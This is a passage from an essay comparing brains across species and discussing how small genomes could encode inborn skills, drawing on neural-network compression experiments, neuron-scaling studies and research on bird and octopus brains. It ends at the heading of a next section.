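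Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in the length and complexity of their tunnels. Pups raised by foster mothers from another of these species still grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so parenting does not explain the difference.

Natural selection can favour inborn skills because they help young animals survive. Zador imagines two species that reach the same level of ability as adults. One starts at 98 per cent of that level, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. More young of the first species survive that month, so it outcompetes the second. Learning is an advantage when the useful facts change too quickly for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

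Inborn structure and learning work together. When young rats first leave the nest, cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, begin to respond to particular places, forming a map. The tendency to form a map is inborn, but the map's contents depend on where the rat goes. Zador suspects that language works in a similar way, and that inherited circuits make it easier to learn the words and grammar of a particular language.

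Most of the striking cases of innate behavior come from animals with short childhoods. Zador acknowledges that humans are an outlier and may spend more time learning than any other animal, and an instinct for digging burrows is not evidence of an inborn ability to reason. But monkeys raised without seeing a face still prefer faces when they first see them, and human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth. A realistic plan for a primate therefore has to include some specific expectations about the world, even if one general learning rule accounts for most later learning.

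### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, a group that includes Zador, used pairs of artificial neural networks to study how such a small genome can specify detailed skills. One network does a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The other, much smaller, acts as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros, somewhat like a set of molecular markers. The small network takes in the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the weights of the large network.

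The two networks improve in turns. The large one starts with random weights and trains on its task for a while. The small one then trains to reproduce the weights that resulted. It can only do so approximately, because it has far fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) of its own. The approximate weights become the large network's new starting point, and the cycle repeats 500 times. At the end, Shuvaev and colleagues built the large network from its "genome" alone and tested it before it had any further training. Guessing would have scored 10 per cent on both of these tasks:

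| Task | Parameters in the large network | Parameters in the genome | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour pictures | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour pictures | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

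Shuffling the digit network's weights reduced its accuracy to chance. The genome had therefore encoded how the connections were arranged as well as their typical strengths. The method also worked for two video games. In one, *BeamRider*, the network still played very well from the start at about 3,500-fold compression.

On the colour pictures, the compressed networks started with a good score but then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that score, so the genome only saved them the early part of training. Results on new tasks were mixed. A genome from the digit task slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. A genome from the colour pictures helped with photographs of house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, although it had 92 times fewer parameters. The benefit came from the network's early layers, which seem to detect features common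 to many images. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible. Ordinary training often led it to tumble along on its head or slide on its back, which earned high rewards. Networks that had passed through the bottleneck ran normally, and they adapted faster when the experimenters increased gravity by 50 per cent. Shuvaev and colleagues take this as a sign that a small genome favours simple solutions that carry over to new conditions. But the compression was only 4.9-fold, so the experiment provides little evidence about a bottleneck as narrow as the human one.

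Compression of a few hundred or a few thousand times is also far short of the 600,000 times or more that a human brain would require. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that their method should scale well, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. But this gives the smallest genome that could label every neuron differently, which may be much too small to make the neurons do anything useful. Some of the compression may come from redundancy in the original networks, since engineers can often delete 90 per cent of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy. The method also copies what a network has learned back into its genome, which animals cannot do, although Shuvaev and colleagues argue that natural selection can have a similar effect over many generations.

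The experiments make it easier to see how a small genome could hold many inborn skills. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the genome that scored 94 per cent on digits occupies about 8 kilobytes, so 64 megabytes could hold about 8,000 like it. Building a web or stalking prey surely takes more information than recognising digits, but a tight limit on the genome could still leave room for many such skills. The experiments do not show how many bits a general learning rule needs, because the small networks encoded only the large networks' starting weights, while the experimenters chose the layout and training procedure.

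## How alike mammalian brains are

A shrew, a monkey and a human all have a brainstem, a cerebellum and an outer sheet of neocortex, in much the same arrangement. The largest mammalian brains weigh about 100,000 times as much as the smallest. If mammalian brains differ mainly in size, human intelligence needed little new design to evolve, because enlarging a system adds hardly anything to its construction plan.

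This argument works only if mammalian brains are alike and their likeness is a sign of a simple plan. They are alike in many ways, though primates differ in one very important way. It is much more doubtful that likeness indicates simplicity.

### Brain parts that grow together

Finlay and Darlington (1995), in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, found that the total size of a brain largely predicts the sizes of its main parts across 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores. This pattern is more regular than it would be if natural selection enlarged one part at a time, giving a species that hunts by sound larger hearing centres and a climber a larger cerebellum. The proportions do change, because some parts, including the neocortex, grow faster than the rest as brains get larger.

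Finlay and Darlington linked this pattern to the timing of development. An embryo's neurons come from precursor cells that divide repeatedly, and different parts of the brain produce their neurons at different times. The order is much the same in a wide range of mammals, and the late parts grow most in large brains. Lengthening the whole schedule can both enlarge the brain and alter its proportions, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose that precursor cells double in number at every round of division, and that one part of a small brain stops after 10 rounds and another after 20. If the schedule becomes 20 per cent longer, the early part gets 2 extra rounds and ends up 4 times as large, while the late part gets 4 extra rounds and ends up 16 times as large.

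This hypothesis, which biologists call "late equals large", implies that selection for any single ability may well enlarge nearly the whole brain, apart from the parts that deal with smell. In *Developmental structure in brain evolution*, Finlay, Darlington and Nicastro (2001) reported that for 9 of 11 brain structures, a species' taxonomic group and body size mattered less than the tendency of the structures' sizes to vary together. A large neocortex might have begun as a by-product of general growth and acquired its uses later.

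*Testing hypotheses of developmental constraints on mammalian brain partition evolution, using marsupials* notes that the hypothesis is controversial. Its rival is mosaic evolution, in which the parts change size independently. *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures* calls it puzzling that both sides rely on the same mammalian data. But when brains differ in size by factors of many thousands, total size can predict a part's size very well overall and still be wrong by a factor of two for a particular species. A part twice the expected size could make a large difference to what an animal can do.

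Stout (2013) accepts the general pattern but sees signs of specialisation in primates, whose visual structures vary together as a system. Dunbar argues in *Confounding explanations* that developmental explanations don't compete with those based on usefulness, since a change can follow the rules of growth and also spread because it helps. Finlay, Darlington and Nicastro replied to critics that they had wanted to divide the variation between shared constraints and changes to particular systems, and that the constraints accounted for an unexpectedly large share.

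So a few controls over growth probably explain much of the variation in the sizes of brain parts. But these controls act on parts that already exist, and we can't infer how complicated a part is from its size.

### The same layers, cells and signals

The neocortex also has similar layers, cell types and signal routes across mammals. It typically has six layers. In placental mammals, 70 to 80 per cent of its neurons are pyramidal cells, which excite other neurons and send signals over long distances. Most of the rest are interneurons, which inhibit their neighbours. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) describes a common route for signals from the senses. They arrive mainly in layer 4, pass up to layers 2 and 3, and then go down to layers 5 and 6, which send the results elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from rodents and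 cats, but touching the whiskers of an opossum, a marsupial, produces responses in layer 4 very similar to those of mice and rats.

Laboratories can keep slices of living cortex working for a time, including human tissue that surgeons have removed during operations. Mahon's review makes it possible to compare pyramidal cells in the upper layers:

| Property | Rodents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one nearby cell connects to another | 12% in mice, 14% in rats | 14% |
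| Typical effect of one cell's signal on another | about 0.5 millivolts | about 0.5 millivolts |
| Simultaneous inputs needed to make a simulated cell fire | about 125 to 145 (rat) | about 125 to 145 |
| Signals that fail to get through | 3.2 to 25% | 0 to 8% |
| Total length of branches in frontal and temporal areas | 1 (mouse) | about 3 times the mouse's |

Human cells are larger and more reliable, but they work in much the same way. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, lists other features that stay roughly constant between small and large brains. Excitatory synapses, through which neurons excite one another, make up 80 to 90 per cent of all synapses in most species. Synapse density varies about fourfold among the species he lists, but it doesn't rise or fall systematically with brain size.

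The thickness of the cortex hardly changes either, from 0.8 millimetres in a mouse to about 3 millimetres in an elephant, whose cortex weighs some 10,000 times as much. Large mammals mostly have a wider sheet instead, which folds to fit inside the skull. According to the "radial unit hypothesis", each founder cell in the embryo gives rise to a narrow column of neurons, so the number of founder cells sets the area of the sheet. That area increases about 10,000-fold from shrews to the largest whales. If every founder cell divides in two at each round, 13 or 14 extra rounds would be enough (2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384), and that change could be specified in a few bits.

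Some of the wiring also follows from a general rule. Finlay (2016), in *Principles of Network Architecture Emerging from Comparisons of the Cerebral Cortex*, discusses a comparison of mice with macaques, monkeys whose cortex has about 200 times the area. In both species, the chance that two places are connected falls exponentially with the distance between them, and this rule predicts several other features of the network. But larger brains rely more on local connections, because their nerve fibres don't lengthen in proportion to the cortex. Fibres from one spot in a mouse's cortex extend up to 10 millimetres, far enough to reach any other spot. In a macaque they extend up to 50 millimetres, only about half the distance they would need to do the same.

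Growth does not explain every difference between mammalian brains. A small mammal has about 10 to 15 distinct cortical areas, whereas humans may have nearly 200. Finlay points out that the number of areas rises regularly with the surface area of the cortex, so general rules might produce many of them. But Mahon reports growing agreement that genes map out the areas in the embryo and activity refines the map later, which leaves room for specific instructions. Human cortex also has two types of deep layer 3 pyramidal cell that mice seem to lack, although some claims about uniquely human cells have been wrong. Anatomists first thought that von Economo neurons, which are large and spindle-shaped, existed only in humans, but later found them in great apes and apparently in elephants and some whales.

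A difference in learning may matter more. In young rodents, a synapse typically strengthens when its input arrives up to 20 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens when the input arrives up to 40 milliseconds afterwards. In adult human tissue, synapses strengthened when the input arrived anywhere from about 5 milliseconds before firing to 100 milliseconds after it, and weakened when it arrived 10 to 20 milliseconds before. Age may explain part of the difference, because rodent synapses also become less able to weaken as the animals mature. But learning rules are part of the construction plan, so a real difference between the species would be a change of design, even if it took few bits to specify.

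Mahon concludes that mammals share a "unity of plan" with many specialisations, and rejects the idea of a single, stereotyped cortical circuit.

### Why primates have more neurons

For much of the 20th century, researchers assumed that all mammalian brains followed the same rules as they grew. If so, two brains of equal mass would contain about the same number of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues tested this with a method called the isotropic fractionator, which turns brain tissue into a soup.

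The method works because each cell has one nucleus. Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014) used it on five hoofed mammals in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*. They cut up a brain, weighed each part and broke down the cells into a liquid suspension of loose nuclei. They stirred the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, stained their DNA and counted them in at least four small samples under a microscope. Multiplying the average density by the volume of liquid gave the total number of cells. A second stain, which sticks to a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, showed what share of the cells were neurons. In a pig's cortex, the share was only about 1 in 11. The results agree well with careful counts in thin slices of brain. However, Kazu and colleagues had just one animal of each species and counted cells in one half of its brain, and their giraffe was a juvenile.

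Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, combined results for 41 species. The table puts their figures for the smoky shrew and for humans beside three of Kazu and colleagues' animals:

| Species | Mass of cortex | Neurons in cortex | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoky shrew | 0.1 g | 9.8 million | 98 million |
| Pig | 36 g | 293 million | 8 million |
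| Greater kudu (an antelope) | 212 g | 793 million | 4 million |
| Giraffe | 390 g | 1.67 billion | 4 million |
| Human | 1,233 g | 16 billion | 13 million |

Among the non-primates, neurons become much sparser as the cortex gets larger. The human cortex is the heaviest of the five, yet it has three times as many neurons per gram as the giraffe's. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues express the pattern as two rules, where *M* is the mass of the cortex and *N* is its number of neurons:

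non-primates: *M* ∝ *N*^1.688

primates: *M* ∝ *N*^1.087

Suppose that a small rodent and a small primate each have a cortex of the same mass with 100 million neurons. Their descendants evolve a cortex 100 times as heavy. To find the new number of neurons, we reverse the rules:

rodent: 100^(1/1.688) ≈ 15, giving about 1.5 billion neurons

primate: 100^(1/1.087) ≈ 69, giving about 6.9 billion neurons

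The two animals still have equal amounts of cortex, but the primate now has more than four times as many neurons. We can also start from the real shrew, which follows the same cortical rule as rodents. The human cortex is 12,330 times as heavy as the shrew's. A non-primate cortex as heavy as the human one would have roughly 265 times as many neurons as the shrew's, or 2.6 billion, about a sixth of the human number.

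The cause seems to be the size of the cells. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues compare the brain to a bowl of peaches, with each stone representing a cell nucleus. Fewer peaches fit in the bowl if they are bigger, so counting the stones reveals their average size. Among most mammals, species with more neurons also have larger neurons on average, perhaps because of longer fibres, thicker branches or bigger cell bodies. Among primates, the average size barely increases. Other brain cells, such as glia, have about the same density in all the species. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues propose that some modification early in the primate line almost stopped the growth in neuron size.

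This means a monkey's brain differs from a rodent's in more than size, which is evidence against the idea that mammals share one brain at different sizes. But the difference may come from a single change in how the brain grows, so it is only weak evidence for a complicated plan. Nobody knows how many genes that change involved.

Humans fit the primate pattern. Herculano-Houzel's group finds that the human cortex has about as many neurons as expected for a primate cortex of its mass. The frontal lobe has long been a popular candidate for the source of human superiority. It is much larger in humans than in chimpanzees, but Mahon cites studies in which it is about as large as expected for a great ape with a human-sized brain. On this view, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, unusual mainly because no other living primate's brain is nearly as large.

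### Elephants, whales and small-brained humans

Elephants and whales are hard cases for any theory that explains intelligence by brain size. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, an elephant's up to 6 and a sperm whale's up to 9.2. Counting cortical neurons instead seems to solve the problem. Mahon gives 6 to 11 billion for animals such as whales and elephants, compared with 12 to 16 billion for humans.

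This solution is reasonably convincing for elephants but much less so for whales. Kazu and colleagues only predicted that whales have fewer cortical neurons than humans, assuming that whales follow the same rule as their hoofed relatives. Estimates based on whale tissue vary widely with the species and the method, and some for large dolphins exceed the human figure. If those estimates are right, the number of cortical neurons alone cannot explain why humans do things that dolphins don't. Hands, life on land and language might matter, or dolphin neurons might work together differently.

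Adjusting for body size doesn't help much. The encephalisation quotient divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its body size. Humans score highest, at 6 to 7, and some dolphins reach 4 to 5. But capuchin monkeys, at 2.4 to 4.8, score higher than chimpanzees and gorillas, at 1.5 to 3, although researchers often consider the apes more intelligent.

Fossils of *Homo floresiensis* raise another difficulty. This human species, about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until around 50,000 years ago. Its brain was about 430 cubic centimetres, close to a great ape's, yet Mahon credits the species with making sophisticated tools. Either such toolmaking needs fewer neurons than a modern human has, or the organisation of this small brain partly made up for its size.

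### Humans and chimpanzees

Comparing humans with chimpanzees removes many of these complications, because the two species are closely related. The most obvious difference is that a human brain has roughly three times the volume of a great ape's. If a chimpanzee's cortex has a third of the mass of a human's, then by the primate rule it would have about 6 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in a human's. Neocortex makes up 70 to 73 per cent of a chimpanzee's brain and 75 to 84 per cent of a human's. In one part of the temporal lobe, each neuron has on average about 2,900 synapses in chimpanzees, 3,550 in gorillas and 4,850 in humans.

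Human brains also do more of their growing after birth. A newborn human's brain is about 28 per cent of its adult size, compared with about 40 per cent for a chimpanzee and 70 per cent for a macaque. The human brain reaches half its adult size by the end of the first year and its full size at the age of five or six. The rapid increase in synapses around birth lasts about four months in macaques and three years in humans. A slower schedule gives experience more time to shape the brain, and a plan can produce one by changing the timing of its existing steps. *Comparative Study of Brain Size Ontogeny* concludes that human brain growth is not exceptional for a mammal.

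None of these measurements shows how the parts of the brain connect. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025) used diffusion MRI to compare connections across the whole cortex in 30 humans, 23 chimpanzees and 8 macaques. Diffusion MRI detects the movement of water, which travels more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can reconstruct the fibres' likely paths. The researchers identified 18 large fibre bundles that all three species share. They then gave every point on the cortex a profile of its probabilities of connecting to each bundle.

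For each point in the human brain, they looked for the point in the other species with the most similar profile. They measured the mismatch between a human profile *p* and another profile *q* with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

The sum runs over the 18 bundles, and the result is zero if the profiles are identical. A high value for even the best match means the other species has no close counterpart to that point in the human brain.

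Bryant and colleagues found that the connections of the human brain differ most from those of chimpanzees and macaques in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. A bundle called the arcuate fascicle connects strongly to the middle of this lobe in humans but much more weakly in the other two species. Another bundle extends to the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes in humans but not in chimpanzees or macaques. The study also found differences in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where most researchers have looked for human uniqueness. These were particularly in connections between the frontal and parietal lobes. Part of the lower frontal lobe has strong arcuate connections in humans, some in chimpanzees and almost none in macaques. Bryant and colleagues therefore suggest that the frontal change began in the ape lineage and the temporal one came later, among our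 own ancestors.

They also checked a database of brain-imaging experiments to see which tasks activate these places. On the left, the middle temporal and lower frontal areas were associated with language. The matching temporal area on the right was associated with emotion, and the nearby junction with social cognition, which includes working out what other people believe. The upper frontal areas were associated with working memory, reasoning and spatial tasks. In BBC Science Focus' *We’ve finally discovered how your brain differs from a chimp’s*, Rogier Mars, who worked on the study, describes the differences as "a bunch of little things".

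These findings weaken the claim that a human brain is simply an enlarged chimpanzee brain, because the human brain's connections have changed in several places. But the changes are extensions of old bundles, and the method could hardly have found anything else, since it described every brain using bundles that all three species have. It also cannot show how many separate instructions the changes needed. One adjustment to fibre growth could affect several areas, and part of the difference might follow from size, because larger brains have different patterns of connection.

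Some of the difference may also develop after birth. Bryant and colleagues cite earlier work on two neighbouring language-related areas. Both differed between adult humans and adult macaques, but only one differed between human infants and adult macaques. The difference in the other area could come from either maturation or experience. Bryant and colleagues could not track such changes in their own study because all their scans came from a narrow range of ages.

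### Language and culture

Humans and chimpanzees differ much more in what they achieve than in their brains. One explanation is that a threefold increase in brain size has a very large effect on intelligence. Another is that humans gained a specific ability, language, which let them share what they learned. A third is that culture lets each generation start with the knowledge of the last, so people can use mathematics, metalworking and medicine that no one could have invented alone.

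Culture can make the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees much wider without any change to the brain's construction plan. Human brains reached roughly their present size and shape at least 35,000 years ago, long before farming, writing or science. Prehistoric cave painters presumably had nearly the same plan as modern engineers, and differed in what they had learned. Comparing a modern engineer with a wild chimpanzee therefore greatly exaggerates the difference that biology makes.

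Yet culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned to speak or use language as children do. Something in the human plan must make people better at acquiring culture. It could be a greater general ability to learn, helped by a larger brain and a longer childhood, or something narrower, such as control of the voice or a strong tendency to attend to other people and copy them.

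The evidence on language fits both possibilities. The arcuate fascicle is important for language, and its growth in humans looks like a specialised change. But it grew on both sides of the brain, including in areas associated with emotion, so Bryant and colleagues warn against explaining this growth by language alone. Mahon notes that some other primates have asymmetries in the areas corresponding to human language areas, and that in baboons and chimpanzees these are related to which hand the animals gesture with. Language may therefore have built on an older communication system. The explanations are hard to separate because humans are the only living species with such a large primate brain, full language and cumulative technology, and any of these could have helped the others develop.

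### The inherited-complexity objection

Even if human brains differed from chimpanzee brains only in size, their shared design could still be extremely complicated. Biologists usually explain a feature shared by related species as inherited from a common ancestor, and *Large-scale comparative neuroimaging* describes the same practice in brain-scan studies. The earliest mammals lived over 200 million years ago. Nervous systems had already been evolving for a very long time by then, and could have accumulated many specialised mechanisms that all later mammals inherited.

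The similarity of mammalian brains shows that the last step to human intelligence was probably small compared with everything that came before it. Like the count of genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees, it doesn't show how long the whole plan is. If two versions of a computer program differ by only ten lines, the update was small, but the program could have a thousand lines or ten million.

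Mammalian brains could even be alike because they are complex. When many parts depend on one another, changing one is likely to disrupt the others, so natural selection tends to preserve the arrangement. A simple design that works well at any size would also last, so we cannot tell from similarity alone whether the design is simple or complex.

Brains with similar general anatomy can also have inborn differences in fine details of wiring that averages hide. Even if nearby neurons have a 14 per cent chance of being connected in both rats and humans, they may not pass the same kinds of information to each other. Similarly, a list of cortical layers and cell types probably wouldn't show which species of deer mouse digs the longer tunnel.

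The comparisons do suggest that the instructions for making a brain larger are short. Mammalian brains weigh from less than a tenth of a gram to more than nine kilograms, but they share many cell types and grow by similar rules. However, a shrew's brain already contains most of the machinery that those instructions enlarge, and we still don't know how long a description that machinery needs.

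## What birds and octopuses add

Mammals inherited so much of their brain design from one ancestor that comparing them cannot show which parts are necessary for intelligence. Birds are a better test. Their line separated from ours about 320 million years ago, long before crows or apes existed, so the two groups must have evolved much of their flexible behaviour separately.

Birds and bats evolved wings independently, which biologists call convergence. This suggests that an animal of that size needs something like a wing to fly. Bats fly without feathers, so feathers are optional. Similarly, a feature that clever birds and clever mammals evolved separately is more likely to be necessary for intelligence, and a feature that only one group has is probably optional.

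This reasoning fails if both groups inherited the feature from a common ancestor. They might then have kept it only because so much else had come to depend on it. So whenever a bird's brain resembles a mammal's, we need to know whether the two groups inherited the shared feature or evolved it separately.

### A forebrain without layers

The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of it is neocortex, which has six layers. In birds, the neurons sit in large clusters instead of these layers. Güntürkün (2021) notes in *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* that researchers always regarded this arrangement as inferior to the cortex.

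Yet the clusters divide the work much as the cortical layers do. One cluster receives visual signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, as layer 4 does in mammals. A second combines them with other signals, as layers 2 and 3 do, and a third sends the results elsewhere, as layers 5 and 6 do. These three clusters belong to the dorsal ventricular ridge, a bulge that makes up most of the bird pallium. A smaller region above it, the hyperpallium, contains another circuit with the same three stages.

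### Many neurons in a small brain

Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted the neurons in birds' brains with the same brain-soup method that Herculano-Houzel, a co-author, had used on mammals. Parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) sets two of the parrots beside two monkeys:

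| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 20.7 g | 3.1 billion | 150 million |
| Squirrel monkey | 30.2 g | 3.2 billion | 106 million |
| Grey parrot | 8.8 g | 1.6 billion | 182 million |
| Owl monkey | 15.7 g | 1.5 billion | 96 million |

Each row comes from only one or two animals. Flight probably explains the difference, because a heavy head makes flying harder, which favours small, tightly packed neurons.

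Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than mammals do. Most of a mammal's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, mammals have about 0.26 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.98 in songbirds and 1.6 in parrots. A parrot and a monkey with the same total number of neurons may therefore have very different numbers in the pallium, the part that matters most for flexible behaviour.

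### How clever are they?

In one common test of self-control, an animal learns to take food from the end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. In a comparison of 36 species, those with larger brains generally did better, and great apes did best. Kabadayi and colleagues then tested ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows, which did about as well as the apes despite their much smaller brains. *Bird brains*, a commentary on this puzzle, suggests that neuron counts may explain it.

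*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports on a much broader set of tests, adapted from tests for primates. Eight hand-raised ravens took them at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months. The tasks included comparing quantities, working out causes and learning from a person. At four months, the ravens already scored about as well as 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans had in earlier work, except on spatial tasks. But eight hand-raised birds are a small and unusual sample, and tests designed for primates may miss much of what either ravens or apes can do.

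Neuron counts do not fully explain these results. A rook, a close relative of the raven, has about 1.5 billion neurons in its whole brain. A chimpanzee has about 6 billion in its cortex alone, as estimated from the primate scaling rule. Either a crow's pallium does more with each neuron, or the tests don't detect what the chimpanzee's extra neurons do.

AI Impacts tried to compare birds and primates with the same number of neurons. It collected reports of how the four animals in the table and their close relatives behave in the wild, and removed clues to whether each was a bird or a monkey. It then asked people to rate how cognitively complex the behaviour seemed. The main analysis used ratings from 77 online workers who had understood the instructions. They rated the macaws and squirrel monkeys well above the other two for tool use, the behaviour they considered the best evidence of intelligence.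 Overall, they did not consistently rate birds or primates higher.

The AI Impacts comparison gives weak support to the idea that neuron count matters more than layout. The result depends heavily on tool use, where the larger and smaller brains differed by about 3.7 points. Gaps in the other categories were 1.5 points or less, and the largest favoured the owl monkey over the macaw in finding its way and choosing shelter. AI Impacts found no reports of wild grey parrots or owl monkeys using tools, but grey parrots can use them in captivity, and few people have studied either animal in the wild. The raters were not experts, and nobody had checked the method against animals whose ranking is already clear. AI Impacts also matched the animals by the number of neurons in the whole brain. If the parrots had more of their neurons in the pallium than the monkeys did, a tie might mean that the monkey's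 cortex does more with each neuron.

### Inherited parts, separate circuits

In February 2025, *Science* published three studies, all using chickens, that bear on an old dispute about where the bird pallium came from. Some biologists match brain parts by their wiring and conclude that birds and mammals inherited the three-station circuit from a common ancestor. Others match them by where they form in the embryo, which suggests that the circuits arose separately.

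Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, injected chick and gecko embryos at different ages with a chemical that labels dividing cells. They later located the labelled neurons to work out when each station of the circuit had formed. In mice, the output neurons form before the input neurons, and most of the neurons that combine signals form last. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the input neurons form first. In its hyperpallium, when a neuron forms does not predict its job. The ridge also grows from a part of the embryo that in mammals mainly produces areas for smell and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion.

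The team then took equal numbers of early-forming neurons from chicks and mice, 6,246 in all, and grouped them by which genes were active. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons came almost entirely from one species, but none of the four groups of inhibitory neurons did. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals inherited their inhibitory neurons from a common ancestor but evolved their sensory circuits separately.

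Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, mapped the cell types of the whole adult chicken pallium and compared them with those of mice and lizards. They found that nearly all the inhibitory types and many excitatory neurons in the hippocampus have clear counterparts in mice, and the team judges both groups to be inherited. Most other excitatory neurons have diverged.

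Zaremba and colleagues found convergence within the chicken brain. The hyperpallium and the nidopallium, the largest part of the ridge, grow from different places in the embryo. Their neurons are still mostly distinct shortly before hatching, but in adults, many neurons in one region are more like their counterparts in the other than like their own neighbours. The researchers suggest that doing similar jobs may have made the neurons alike.

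Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, trained neural networks to predict a cell's type from the DNA of its active enhancers, which are stretches that help switch genes on in particular cells. Networks trained on mouse or human cells could also sort chicken cells into the right broad classes. The match was close for inhibitory neurons and looser for excitatory ones. Hecker and colleagues leave open whether the looser similarities evolved independently or were inherited from cell types in the common ancestor.

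Both teams found that neurons in another part of the ridge, the mesopallium, most resemble neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. But mesopallial neurons mostly connect with other parts of the forebrain, whereas many of their closest matches in mice send signals to the thalamus. Neurons with similar genetic programs can evidently do different jobs, so we can't work out a brain's circuit from a list of its cell types.

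### The case for an ancient circuit

In *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain* (2020), Stacho and colleagues had reached a different conclusion by studying the wiring. They used polarised light to see which way the nerve fibres run, then injected tracers to follow individual pathways. The fibres formed column-like circuits that repeat across the hyperpallium and the sensory parts of the ridge, with layer-like connections running across them. Stacho and colleagues thought birds and mammals had probably inherited a small circuit of this kind and modified it. Güntürkün adds that information flows between regions of a pigeon's pallium in a remarkably similar way to how it does in mammals.

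The disagreement is mainly about evolutionary history, since Rueda-Alaña and colleagues accept that the adult circuits are alike. They favor convergent evolution partly because nobody has confirmed such a circuit in fish or found one in amphibians. They concede that their methods cannot rule out a common origin, because evolution could have preserved a useful circuit while changing how embryos build it. They also assume that inherited circuits must develop in similar ways, so a biologist who rejects that assumption can accept all their measurements but not their conclusion.

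Convergence seems the better explanation, because the timing, place of origin and excitatory cells differ so much. It also makes the similarity more informative, since an inherited circuit could be a historical accident that both groups were stuck with. But the similarity is very general. Almost any device that responds to the world has to take in signals, combine them and send something out, so finding these three stages twice tells us little about how the combining works.

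### The octopus

The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. AI Impacts points out that an octopus has no spinal cord and shares no brain structures with birds or mammals.

An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, about two-thirds of them in its arms. Each arm can control much of the detail of its own movements, and the central brain seems to give more general commands. Octopuses can learn to open jars and find their way through simple mazes, and some carry coconut shells around to use later as shelters.

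There is much less evidence for octopuses than for birds. Octopuses are difficult to keep, most live only a year or two, and many experiments have used only a few animals. No one has given them a set of tests as broad as the ravens', so we can't say how their abilities compare with those of a crow or a monkey. Still, they show that a nervous system can support some flexible behaviour without any kind of pallium.

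### Many designs or one hidden circuit?

One reading of this evidence is that many architectures work once an animal has enough neurons. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* argues from birds that complex cognition doesn't require a primate's brain architecture, or even a mammal's. Ravens lack the six-layered sheet of the mammalian cortex, so the kinds of problem-solving they manage can't require it. The mammalian order of neuron formation and many mammalian excitatory cell types don't seem to be required either. Neuron numbers fit this reading fairly well. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a survey in which bird species with more neurons in the pallium were also more inventive, although this correlation doesn't show that the extra neurons are the cause.

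Alternatively, all the successful brains may share a circuit hidden by their outward differences. The three-station circuit is the best candidate in birds and mammals, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues suspect that evolution has few efficient ways to arrange a circuit for this job. To test this properly, we would need to know whether an octopus has an equivalent circuit.

The anatomical evidence supports the first reading more, but both could be true. Brains with different layers and cell types could still learn by similar rules, much as computers with different chips can run the same program. All of these animals inherited neurons, and connections that change with experience, from very distant ancestors, so comparing them can't show whether intelligence depends on these shared components, or how complicated those components are.

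Having many workable designs doesn't make any of them simple. Birds suggest that some of the instructions for building a mammal's cortex are peculiar to mammals, so intelligence may not require all of them. It is hard to judge how many it requires from chickens, because they are not known for their intelligence. Crows and parrots have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than other birds do, and Ströckens (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance*, proposes that crows' abilities come from large numbers of neurons in the areas that combine information. If a raven's pallium is otherwise much like a chicken's, a clever bird may have needed few new instructions to evolve.

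## Whether the cortex repeats one circuit

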